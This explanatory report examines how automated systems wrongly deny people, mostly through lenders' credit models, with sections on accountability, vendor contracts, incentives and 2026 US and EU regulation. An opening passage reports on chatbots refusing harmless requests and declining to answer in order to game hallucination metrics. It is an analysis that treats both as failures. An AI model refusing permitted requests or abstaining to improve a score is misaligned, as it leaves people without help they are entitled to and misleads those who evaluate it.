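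Developers now often report both kinds of test. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic reported that the model responded safely to about 98% of requests that broke the company's rules and refused fewer than 0.1% of harmless ones. A model that refused everything would have scored a perfect 100% on the first test, but it would also have refused 100% of the harmless requests. The second test can still miss wrongful refusals if all its questions are obviously harmless, such as requests for cake recipes. A model can pass such a test and still refuse to answer a nurse who asks about a fatal dose.

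Chatbots can also abstain because they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it guessed:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions it declined to answer)

Here are four invented models, each asked 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
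|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 65 | 35 | 0 | 100% | 65% |
| Sometimes declines | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 60% |
| Often declines | 30 | 7 | 63 | 10% | 30% |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The last model has the best possible hallucination rate. This rate is defined, unlike the default rate of a lender that makes no loans, so no software error would warn anyone. Measuring accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, alongside the hallucination rate exposes the problem.

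Artificial Analysis also combines the two in an index that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining. When the firm introduced the index in November 2025, only three of the models it had tested scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. A program that declined every question would have scored zero, higher than nearly all of them, so readers still need to see accuracy separately.

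Declining to answer can still be an improvement. OpenAI researchers argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that tests which reward only correct answers teach models to guess. The company illustrated this with two of its models on a test of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, answering 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answering 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. By Artificial Analysis's formula, the hallucination rate fell from 99% to 33%, while accuracy fell by two points.

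### Where the comparison with lending fails

An auditor can check a denied insurance claim by comparing the patient's medical records with the coverage rules. A fraud finding can be tested against old payslips, and anyone can read a question that a chatbot refused. A denied loan can't be checked this way because it has no repayment record. Insurers and benefits agencies can estimate their wrongful denials from a random sample of files, as the inspector general did in 2022, so they have less excuse for not knowing the number than a lender, which would have to approve some applicants at random and wait a year to see who repaid.

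The difference is smaller for some medical decisions. Experts can say whether a patient met the rules for another two weeks in a nursing facility, but they can't observe whether those two weeks would have prevented a fall at home. A program that predicts how much care people need has the same gap in its data as a model that predicts default. If nH Predict's records come partly from patients whose insurers stopped paying early, it could treat short stays as normal.

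Denials also affect profit differently in insurance, because an insurer collects its premiums in advance, while a lender earns nothing from a loan it denies. If an insurer receives $12,000 a year for each member and would normally spend $10,000 on care, denying every claim would raise its profit from $2,000 to $12,000 per member, until members left or a regulator intervened. This insurer would do well on the profit test that exposes an overly strict lender, so a tester has to review a sample of denials instead.

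In Michigan and Australia, people who were wrongly judged also lost money they already had. A denied borrower can apply to another lender, but someone whose tax refund was taken to pay a false debt has no other agency to turn to.

Chatbots are the easiest of the three to test. In an afternoon, and without harming anyone, a developer can ask a model the same harmless question a thousand times, reword it, and compare the answers with an older version's.

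## Who should answer for a model's decisions

When a lender's model wrongly denies thousands of people, the lender can blame the vendor that built it, the vendor can blame the lender's threshold, and both can blame the employee who signed the denials. An applicant can't tell which of them is right. The deploying organisation, here the lender, should answer to applicants for every decision, and the vendor should answer to the lender for its part in the harm.

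Answering for a decision means explaining it, correcting it if it was wrong, and sometimes paying compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and so consider only who must pay. An applicant who was denied a loan because of a misread payslip may want the loan more than compensation.

### The case for holding the lender responsible

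The lender chooses what the model is for and sets its threshold. In the earlier pool of 10,000 applicants, the same predictions led to 7,000 loans with a 10% threshold and 500 with a 2% threshold, and a vendor would have had no say in that choice. The lender also keeps the profit from the loans, holds the repayment records, and can stop using the model within hours. Only the lender can lend to a random sample of the applicants the model denied to find out whether the denials were right.

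The lender is also the only party the applicant deals with. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) points out that a computer can't consider a kind of information it has no input for. Someone whose income fell during cancer treatment has to explain that to a person, and the vendor, whose name the applicant may never learn, has no one to take applicants' calls.

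In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. So many people contribute to a system that nobody seems to be at fault, developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and software companies own their products but refuse liability for them. A single denied loan can involve all four: the data, modeling and credit teams each contributed to the decision, the IT department calls a misread payslip a glitch, the branch tells the applicant that "the system" declined the loan, and the vendor's license excludes damages. If the lender must answer for the decision regardless, it can no longer use the first three as excuses. The fourth concerns software companies, so Nissenbaum's argument also supports making vendors liable.

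Economists and lawyers also use a separate argument, developed by the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Suppose excessive denials would cost a lender's applicants $500,000 a year. The lender could prevent them with approval charts and benchmark tests for $50,000. The vendor would have to spend $200,000, since it would first need to obtain the lender's applications and repayment records. The 10,000 applicants could protect themselves only by each applying to a second lender, at $100 apiece, or $1 million in total.

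If the lender is liable, it will spend the $50,000. If the vendor is liable, it will spend $200,000 or pay the lender to do the tests for less. If neither is liable, the lender risks only its own lost business, and the applicants won't spend $1 million to avoid a $500,000 loss. The two companies can settle their shares in a contract, but the applicants have no part in it, so whether either company is liable matters more to them than which one.

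The easiest way to prevent harm depends on its cause. When a vendor changes a lender's model without notice, the lender needs a testing program to catch a change that the vendor could have announced by email.

### Vendors that withhold information

In *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, McKenzie (2026) argues that banks are becoming accountable for decision systems they did not design and have no real insight into. In *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, Campbell (2026) reports a similar complaint from American regulators. They say that core providers, the companies that run banks' central systems, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on their suppliers.

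The Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups describe the problem from the banks' side in *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), which covers third-party risk management (TPRM). Large vendors may refuse to share test results or performance data, and banks often have no other supplier. Vendors update AI models continuously, and even a vendor acting in good faith may be unable to explain its model fully.

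Many mortgage lenders rely on the same few suppliers for automated decisions. Han examined 24.4 million applications to 4,487 American lenders from 2019 to 2023, in the six states with the most filings. Two automated underwriting systems handled 78% to 90% of automated decisions each year, and over a third of the lenders sent more than 99% of their automated decisions through a single provider.

A lender can detect excessive denials without seeing inside the model. It can count approvals, rerun benchmark applications and have people read a random sample of denials. The model's secrecy is therefore a better excuse for not finding the cause of excessive denials than for not noticing them. If the lender can't run even these checks, it can choose not to let the model deny applications on its own.

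The industry groups ask regulators not to penalize banks for lacking information that no vendor will sell them, and to study whether to make more use of their power to examine vendors directly. The American Bankers Association also wants regulators to examine more vendors, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Banks would benefit from having someone else do this work, but examining a vendor that serves a thousand banks once would cost less than having each bank ask it the same questions.

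Shared liability deals with most of this objection. The applicant claims the full loss from the lender, which then recovers the vendor's share from the vendor. If each company instead owed the applicant only its own share, the applicant would have to prove who caused what, using records that both companies keep private. A small lender whose vendor insists on excluding all liability would have to pay for the vendor's mistakes. That is a reason to limit such exclusions by law, but it doesn't justify leaving the applicant with the loss. US regulators have proposed guidance, not yet adopted, that would keep banks liable for vendors that carry out regulated banking activities for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

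### The responsibility gap

A more philosophical objection is that nobody may deserve the blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias argues that the maker or operator of a machine that learns can't, in principle, predict what it will do, and so can't be morally responsible for its actions. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

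The argument applies less to many credit models, which stay fixed between updates, than to systems that keep learning from each case. Even when a system does keep learning, the lender only has to foresee the kind of failure. Any lender can predict that a model may become too strict, and can watch for it, even though no one could have predicted a particular denial. The lender also chose to hand the decision over to the model. It may be unrealistic for society to give up learning machines, but an individual lender can usually return to an older scorecard.

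Matthias is partly right. A lender may test its model well, monitor it every day and still deny someone because of a fault that nobody could reasonably have found. Blaming an employee for that would be unfair, because blame depends on what people could have known. But the lender can still owe the applicant an explanation and a new decision, just as a careful driver who breaks someone's fence still has to help mend it. That duty can rest on the lender having made the original decision and profited from the system.

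The same distinction helps when many people contribute to a decision and none controls the whole process. If an analyst cleaned the data, a vendor trained the model and a committee set the threshold, it may be impossible to find out afterward who was at fault. The lender can decide beforehand who must notice each kind of failure, so that it doesn't have to rely on finding out later.

### Blame that lands on front-line staff

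If an organisation has to answer for a failure, its managers may look for an employee to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, along with the press coverage that followed, and found that people often held responsible a human who had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the employee nearest the failure takes the blame, which protects the system and its designers.

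A loan reviewer can easily become a crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Suppose a lender gives each reviewer 100 denials to check in an eight-hour day, which leaves under five minutes per file, and shows the risk score first. The reviewer's name is on every denial, but someone else chose the workload, what the screen shows first and the threshold for denial. Before a manager blames a reviewer, an investigator should check whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to reach a different decision. If any of these was missing, the person who designed the review should answer for the result.

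Elish's account is therefore mainly a warning about how the lender divides responsibility internally, rather than an objection to making the lender responsible. The lender has to ensure that each person answers only for what they can control.

### Roles inside the lender

| Role | Decides | Evidence the role needs | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | When to change the model, and what threshold to propose | Approval and default rates by segment; benchmark results after every change | Can pause the model |
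| Independent validator | Whether the model is fit to use | The test data, trivial baselines and random approval sample | Can block a launch or a restart |
| Monitoring team | Whether a signal counts as an alarm | Daily counts, control charts and vendors' notices | Its duty officer can pause the model at any hour |
| Reviewers | Whether to uphold a single denial | The applicant's complete file | Can hold a decision, and report a pattern to the validator |
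| Senior executive | The model's purpose, its limits and the testing budget | Losses and approvals side by side; unresolved findings | Can withdraw the model |
| Board | How much loss and how much exclusion the lender will accept; executives' pay | The same paired figures over several years; the validator's own report | Can order the executive to withdraw the model |

Each model should have one named owner at the lender who answers for its decisions, even if the lender bought the model. Otherwise, lenders tend to treat a purchased model as the vendor's concern, and nobody at the lender checks its approval rate. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes non-binding material that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, issued for examiners. The material suggests that a bank's board and senior management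 name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI.

A bank can't rely on supervisors to fill in the rest of the table. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the American guidance revised in 2026 no longer sets out explicit expectations for boards. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* interprets the same guidance as putting more weight on the quality of a validator's review than on strict independence. That may suit a small lender with two analysts, who could validate each other's models. But the validator still shouldn't report to the model's owner, who might deny the validator a promotion over an honest finding.

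Reviewers need a way to report problems without going through their own manager. They are often the first to read the files of good applicants whom the model has denied, but a single file proves little. If three reviewers each report a run of strange denials in the same week, the validator can test whether something has changed.

### Why pay matters as much as titles

Suppose the lender pays the model owner a bonus of $50,000 for each percentage point the default rate is below 6%. With model A's 5% default rate, the owner earns $50,000. With model B, which reaches 1% by denying 95% of applicants, the owner earns $250,000, although the lender makes only about a tenth of the profit it makes with model A. The bonus therefore rewards the owner for a model that denies too many applicants, which is the fault the other roles exist to catch.

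Giving everyone else the same bonus wouldn't help, because they would all have a reason to miss the same mistake, even if their roles looked independent on an organization chart. A validator would gain by passing strict models, a monitoring team by treating a fall in approvals as good news, reviewers by upholding denials, and an executive by leaving approvals out of the board's report. Paying them all for lending volume instead would create the opposite incentive, to approve too many loans.

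The model owner's bonus could depend on profit per applicant, which falls when the model denies people it should approve. The owner should get no bonus if approvals in any important segment drop below the agreed floor. The lender should pay the bonus only after the loans are old enough to show who defaulted. Pay for validators, monitors and reviewers should not depend on defaults or loan volume. The lender can judge them on whether they catch planted errors, how quickly they report a fault, and whether later evidence supports their findings.

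Supervisors can have one-sided incentives too. The Consumer Bankers Association report says that an examiner who demands too much paperwork from a bank faces no consequences, while one who misses a serious risk may damage their career. Banks have an obvious interest in making this argument, but a bank that finds it persuasive should check whether its own reviewers face the same one-sided penalties.

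### Authority and evidence

How much should a lender let a model decide by itself? Han proposes that the authority an organisation gives an AI system should never exceed the evidence it keeps to reconstruct the system's decisions. In simplified form,

gap = evidence needed to justify the authority − evidence kept

with the gap counted as zero if the lender has kept enough. The evidence needed grows with the system's authority, from assisting a person, to recommending a decision, to acting with approval, to acting alone. A program that summarizes a file needs few records, because a person still decides. If the same program can deny the loan, an auditor must be able to find out months later why it did so.

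Han distinguishes explaining a decision from reproducing it. The lender can preserve much of the explanation without the vendor's help by storing the applicant's data, the threshold and any reports that one program passed to another. Reproducing the decision also requires the model version that made it, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

The version matters in cases like one of Han's, where the old credit model denied an applicant near the threshold and the new one referred the applicant to a person. An auditor with only the new model would find no denial to explain. Using the old model, Han reproduced the denial and then tested the stated reasons by changing three of the applicant's features, one at a time. Each change brought the risk below the cut-off for denial, as the reasons implied.

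A lender that finds a gap can require a person's approval, keep fuller records, or preserve the exact model and settings, which may mean running the model in-house. Extra paperwork doesn't necessarily help, because thousands of pages of logs can still omit the one report that changed an income of $4,550 to $1,050.

Keeping all these records takes storage and reduces speed and flexibility, and Han has not tested whether organisations that follow the principle make better decisions. Being able to reconstruct a decision also doesn't show that it was good. A model that denies everyone is extremely easy to reconstruct because its only rule is "deny". Good records may therefore justify letting a model act alone only if it has already passed tests of the quality of its decisions.

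### What to put in the purchase contract

A lender that buys its model has to obtain much of this evidence by contract. The contract should give it at least the following:

- Notice of changes. The vendor announces every change to the model, its settings or its data sources 30 days ahead, or the same day for an urgent security fix. This includes changes by the vendor's own suppliers, with whom the lender has no contract.
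- Access for testing. The lender can run its benchmark on a new version before the switch, and the vendor may not train on those applications or look at them to improve its score.
- Logs. For each application, the lender receives the inputs, the model version, the predicted risk and the reasons, in a format it can read after the contract ends.
- Outcome data. The lender owns its decisions and repayment records, and can use them to test a rival's model.
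- The right to suspend. The lender can stop the model or return to the previous version immediately, without a penalty, and the vendor keeps that version available for at least six months.

The industry groups call this last kind of arrangement a "circuit breaker", meaning the controls and rights that let a bank detect a failing system, isolate it and switch to another supplier or to manual work. They want supervisors to judge banks more on these than on how much paperwork was collected before launch. That seems right for excessive denials, because the vendor may have since replaced the model the paperwork describes.

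A small lender may not get every term it asks for. It should hold out for the logs and the right to suspend, because it can partly make up for a lack of notice by testing more often. If the vendor charges $1 per score, running the benchmark's 50 plainly strong applicants every day would cost $18,250 a year. Without a right to suspend, the lender might discover a fault on the first day and still have to keep paying for the denials.

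### A vendor update that nobody noticed

Suppose a large bank uses a vendor's model to decide online applications for personal loans, and receives 5,000 applications a month. The vendor installs an update without giving the notice its contract requires. Approvals fall from 70% to 5%, and nobody at the bank reacts for two months.

The monthly report covers only losses, so the results look excellent. Missed first payments drop. If the bank's estimates are accurate, the money it sets aside for defaults on new loans falls from $875,000 a month to $12,500. The bank would have earned the lost interest over the following years, so the current quarter's profit may even rise. Online loans are a small part of the bank's business, so the fall in lending is hard to see in the total.

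Based on the figures for models A and B, the bank makes 500 loans instead of 7,000. Of the 6,500 extra people it denies, 345 would have defaulted and 6,155 would have repaid. It loses about $3.2 million in expected profit, or $53,000 a day.

| Who | Answers for | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| The bank as a whole | All 6,500 extra denials | The applicants |
| Vendor | Changing the model without the promised notice | The bank |
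| Model owner | Leaving the approval rate unread for two months | The senior executive |
| Monitoring team | Having no approval alarm, or ignoring one | The senior executive |
| Validator | Accepting a monitoring plan that covered only losses | The board |
| Reviewers | Reporting a pattern, if they had the time and authority to see one | The validator |
| Senior executive | Running the product on a report without approvals, and organizing the remedy | The board and the supervisor |
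| Board | Accepting that report, and any bonus tied to losses | Shareholders and the supervisor |

Different facts could change some of these judgments. If the vendor did give notice and the owner never opened it, the owner answers for the first day as well as the next 59. If the monitoring team asked for an approval chart and the executive refused to pay for it, the team did its job. If the reviewers were told only to check that the system had applied the threshold, they would have found no errors, and whoever wrote those instructions should answer for that.

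The bank and the vendor then have to divide the $3.2 million loss. A weekly control chart would have revealed the fault within seven days, when the bank had lost about $373,000. If the contract charges the vendor for that week and the bank for everything after it, because the bank should have noticed, the vendor pays only 12% of a loss that an email could have prevented. If they split the later losses equally, the vendor pays about $1.8 million and the bank $1.4 million, which gives both good reason to be more careful.

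None of that money reaches the applicants. The bank should tell them that a fault affected their applications, correct any false reasons in its letters, and offer new decisions. It should also compensate people who can show that the fault cost them money, such as those who took a more expensive loan from another lender. To find the 6,500, it can run the previous version of the model on all 9,500 applications it denied during the two months. If the vendor has deleted that version and the bank kept no copy, people will have to read the files instead, which would take 4,750 hours at half an hour per file.

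## What the law and bank supervisors require of lenders

The bank in the last example denied 6,155 people who would have repaid, but it may have broken few of the rules for American lenders. As of December 2026, American and European rules cover how a lender manages its models, what it tells the people it denies, and whether it discriminates between groups. None of the rules described here limits how many good borrowers a lender may turn away.

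### The American guidance on model risk

For fifteen years, American bank examiners assessed models against guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance describes good practice in general terms. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened, for example through back-testing (trying the model on past periods) or outlier analysis. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. "Effective challenge" is critical analysis by experts with the knowledge to find faults, the independence to be objective, and the influence to get the model changed. The same principles apply to a model the bank buys. Even if the vendor withholds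 its code or data, the bank should have the model validated and keep comparing its results with real outcomes.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models. The guidance affects online lenders that aren't banks only through the banks they work with. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can act on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote adds that supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking.

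SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" and listed damage to a bank's reputation among them. SR 26-2 narrows this to "adverse financial consequences". An applicant wrongly denied a loan may well lose money, but the examples in the guidance are harms to the bank, such as financial losses and errors in its accounts. An applicant's loss therefore matters under the guidance mainly when it also harms the bank financially.

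Excessive denials usually reduce a bank's profit. The bank in the vendor example lost about $3.2 million in expected profit, which it could reasonably record as a model risk. But outcomes analysis might not reveal the loss, because denied applicants have no repayment record. Model B predicts five defaults among its 500 loans and five occur, so its prediction matches the outcome exactly. The guidance lets a bank's approach depend on the data it has, and doesn't discuss how to learn about applicants the model rejected.

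Another gap is that the guidance's definition of a model excludes rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. This probably excludes a policy of refusing anyone with less than two years of credit history. The guidance more easily covers a threshold that is far too strict, because it warns that even a sound model can be risky if a bank misuses it.

The OCC introduced the guidance to national banks in a 2026 bulletin, *Model Risk Management*, which also rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. In the bulletin, the agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

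An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, supports removing a framework that didn't suit language models but objects to putting nothing in its place. It also doubts that the new guidance is really optional. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being labeled guidance, and examiners may keep asking the same questions. Others worry that examiners now have too little power. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat, concerned about cyber risks from AI rather than loan denials, wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks.

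### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC (2026) issued a framework on November 4 that partly fills the gap for generative and agentic AI. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order of that autumn, but the term includes everything that American law already defined as artificial intelligence, so a loan-processing chatbot would qualify. The first use it lists is credit decisions. Ordinary credit models remain under the April guidance.

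The framework has sixteen components grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that the worse the possible consequences of a failure, the stronger the controls should be, however simple the technology. A basic program that can make payments may need stronger controls than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents.

According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework, the factors a bank may use to classify a system include customer impact and whether a decision can be reversed. The summary also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Both would help denied applicants more than anything in SR 26-2. An examiner therefore has more prompting to consider customers when a bank uses a language model to decide on loans than when it uses a conventional scorecard, even though a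 scorecard can deny just as many people.

None of this binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't even expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, published its objections later that month. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group argues that the framework does not address the risk that a model will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to work out how AI affects fair lending. Phillip Basil of the group added that it omits the basic supervisory principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. He also called it inconsistent about whether AI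 is a separate category of risk.

The text partly supports Basil's last point. The framework tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and doesn't require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk, though Morrison Foerster's summary says boards and senior managers may establish one. His point about responsibility is only partly right, because the same passage mentions naming accountable executives. However, the passage covers only what a board may do and doesn't specify what the board must answer for.

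The OCC explains its approach by noting that the technology, its uses and its risks are changing, so it intends to update the framework regularly. It also argues that banks differ too much for one set of controls, that AI mostly changes risks they already manage, and that well-controlled AI can lower costs and expand access to credit. These are fair reasons for not prescribing particular tests, but they don't explain why examiners shouldn't routinely ask for approval rates, which any bank can calculate whatever technology it uses.

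In a separate report, Better Markets called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. Federal law already requires an explanation for most denials.

### Reasons for a denial

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of a denial, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) confirms that these reasons must be specific and accurate even when the lender uses a machine-learning model. Telling an applicant "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough. If a credit report or similar record contributed to the denial, the lender must also name the company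 that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes.

A lender can obey these rules and still deny far too many people. Suppose it lowers the maximum default risk it accepts from 10% to 2%, then refuses someone with a 3% risk. Its denial letter gives the reason as "limited credit history", which is true because a longer history would have brought the applicant's risk below 2%. The lender doesn't have to disclose its threshold or how many other people it refused.

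The rules would work better against a broken model. If a fault gives every applicant a 90% risk of default, no fact about the applicant affects the decision, so a denial letter that cites a short credit history or low income is false. Han's check would reveal this by changing the data behind a stated reason and rerunning the application.

Regulation B excuses inadvertent mistakes in these notices, but only if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to avoid them and corrects the mistake as soon as possible after discovering it. A lender that never tested its model would struggle to use that defense. Applicants can sue for their actual losses. They can also seek punitive damages, which in a class action can't exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

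### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

ECOA also prohibits discrimination based on characteristics such as race, sex and age. For decades, regulators recognized two kinds, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender causes disparate impact when it uses a neutral rule that harms one group more, unless the rule serves a business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The search for a fairer model at Upstart was based on the disparate impact doctrine.

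As recently as January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was applying disparate impact liability to credit models. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes how examiners assessed lenders' testing for disparate impact and their searches for less discriminatory alternatives. That April, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact liability. The ABA Banking Journal reported that in July the OCC dropped disparate impact from bank examinations but continued to look for disparate treatment. The OCC's examination handbook, *Fair Lending* (2023), still shows the deleted passages, struck through.

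The CFPB then amended Regulation B so that, from July 21, 2026, ECOA does not cover disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* describes this as the first time in nearly 50 years that the federal government has held that the law doesn't allow disparate impact claims. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and published the final rule in April 2026 as proposed.

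A neutral criterion that serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic is illegal only if the lender designed or applied it intending to favor or harm a group. Machine-learning models often find such proxies without anyone intending it. PYMNTS reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records used in underwriting could act as proxies for unfair lending.

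The CFPB argues that it is following the words of ECOA, but courts may reject its reading. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that Congress modeled ECOA on employment law, under which the Supreme Court had already allowed disparate impact claims, and later amended the act several times without objecting to the doctrine. In 2015 the Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that law refers to the consequences of an action. ECOA has no equally clear wording, which supports the CFPB's position, although the act's history supports the other side. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows these claims, and since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate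 Impact and Discouragement Standards* also considers the outcome uncertain.

The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule thrown out. Its lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart.

For now, disparate impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other home-related loans, and under some state laws. Lenders also have reason to keep testing where federal regulators no longer ask for it. A lawyer quoted in Bank Director's *AI executive order raise new questions for fair lending compliance* warns that banks that stop testing will risk their reputations, and the article adds that examiners under a future president could review today's loans. Applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, longer than a presidential term.

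### Massachusetts and Colorado

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement under state law with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, over allegations about its lending models. No court ruled on the allegations.

The attorney general alleged that Earnest's scoring used the default rate of former students at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A student with good prospects could score worse because earlier students had defaulted. The same default rates had led some colleges to leave the federal loan program. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had automatically denied some applicants because of their immigration status, had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and had sent denial letters with inaccurate reasons. The settlement requires the company to test its models for unfair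 lending, keep written policies and controls, and report to the state.

The case shows that a state can penalize a lender for not testing, even after federal examiners have stopped asking about disparate impact. But the harm was a difference between groups, so if Earnest had denied equal shares of applicants from every group, the case would have rested mainly on the inaccurate letters.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, including those on loans. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and focuses on what people can find out and challenge.

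Under Colorado law, a lender must tell applicants that it uses an automated system. If the system materially influences a denial, the lender has 30 days to describe its role in plain language and explain the applicant's rights, including the right to correct wrong data and to get "meaningful human review", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, must consider the original evidence, and must not simply defer to the system. An applicant can correct a monthly income recorded as $1,050 that should be $4,550, but has no right to correct the prediction itself. A federal denial letter can double as the Colorado notice if it contains everything both laws require.

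The law also requires vendors to tell lenders within a reasonable time about any update likely to change a system's results, so the vendor in the previous section's example would probably have broken it. If a decision breaks the state's discrimination laws, a court divides the fault between vendor and lender. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a problem first, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

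The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1 and published a draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies would see the final rules only shortly before the rules applied. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw noted that this promise isn't binding and asked that companies get at least a year to comply.

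California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They are part of a state privacy law that exempts much of the personal data financial companies hold, so they will affect consumer lending less than Colorado's law.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect fraud. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring model and uses it is both the provider and the deployer.

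| Matter | The provider must | The deployer must |
|---|---|---|
| Data and accuracy | Use suitable, representative data, look for bias, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions | Make sure the data it feeds in are relevant and representative |
| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
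| After launch | Monitor the system, correct faults and report serious incidents | Monitor it, and suspend it and alert the provider if it poses a risk |
| People affected | Manage risks to their health, safety and fundamental rights | Assess those effects on rights before first use, and tell applicants about the system |

Banks can meet some of the monitoring and record-keeping duties through the financial rules they already follow. Breaking the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

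These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. A system already in use by the starting date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so some lenders may be able to use an old model for years without following these rules.

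The fundamental rights assessment could help wrongly denied applicants the most. A deployer has to identify who may be harmed, how, and what it will do if that happens, and an honest assessment of a credit model should mention the creditworthy applicants it rejects. But the Act doesn't require the deployer to estimate how many there are. It also lets the provider choose how to measure accuracy, within limits, so a thoroughly documented model could still look good only because it approves so few people.

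### Two rulings on credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, already restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A lender can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, allowed by law or based on explicit consent. It must then usually let the applicant speak to a person, give their side and contest the decision.

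In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided how this applies to credit bureaus. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When she asked what data it held and how the score worked, SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It argued that it only produced the score and that lenders made the decisions.

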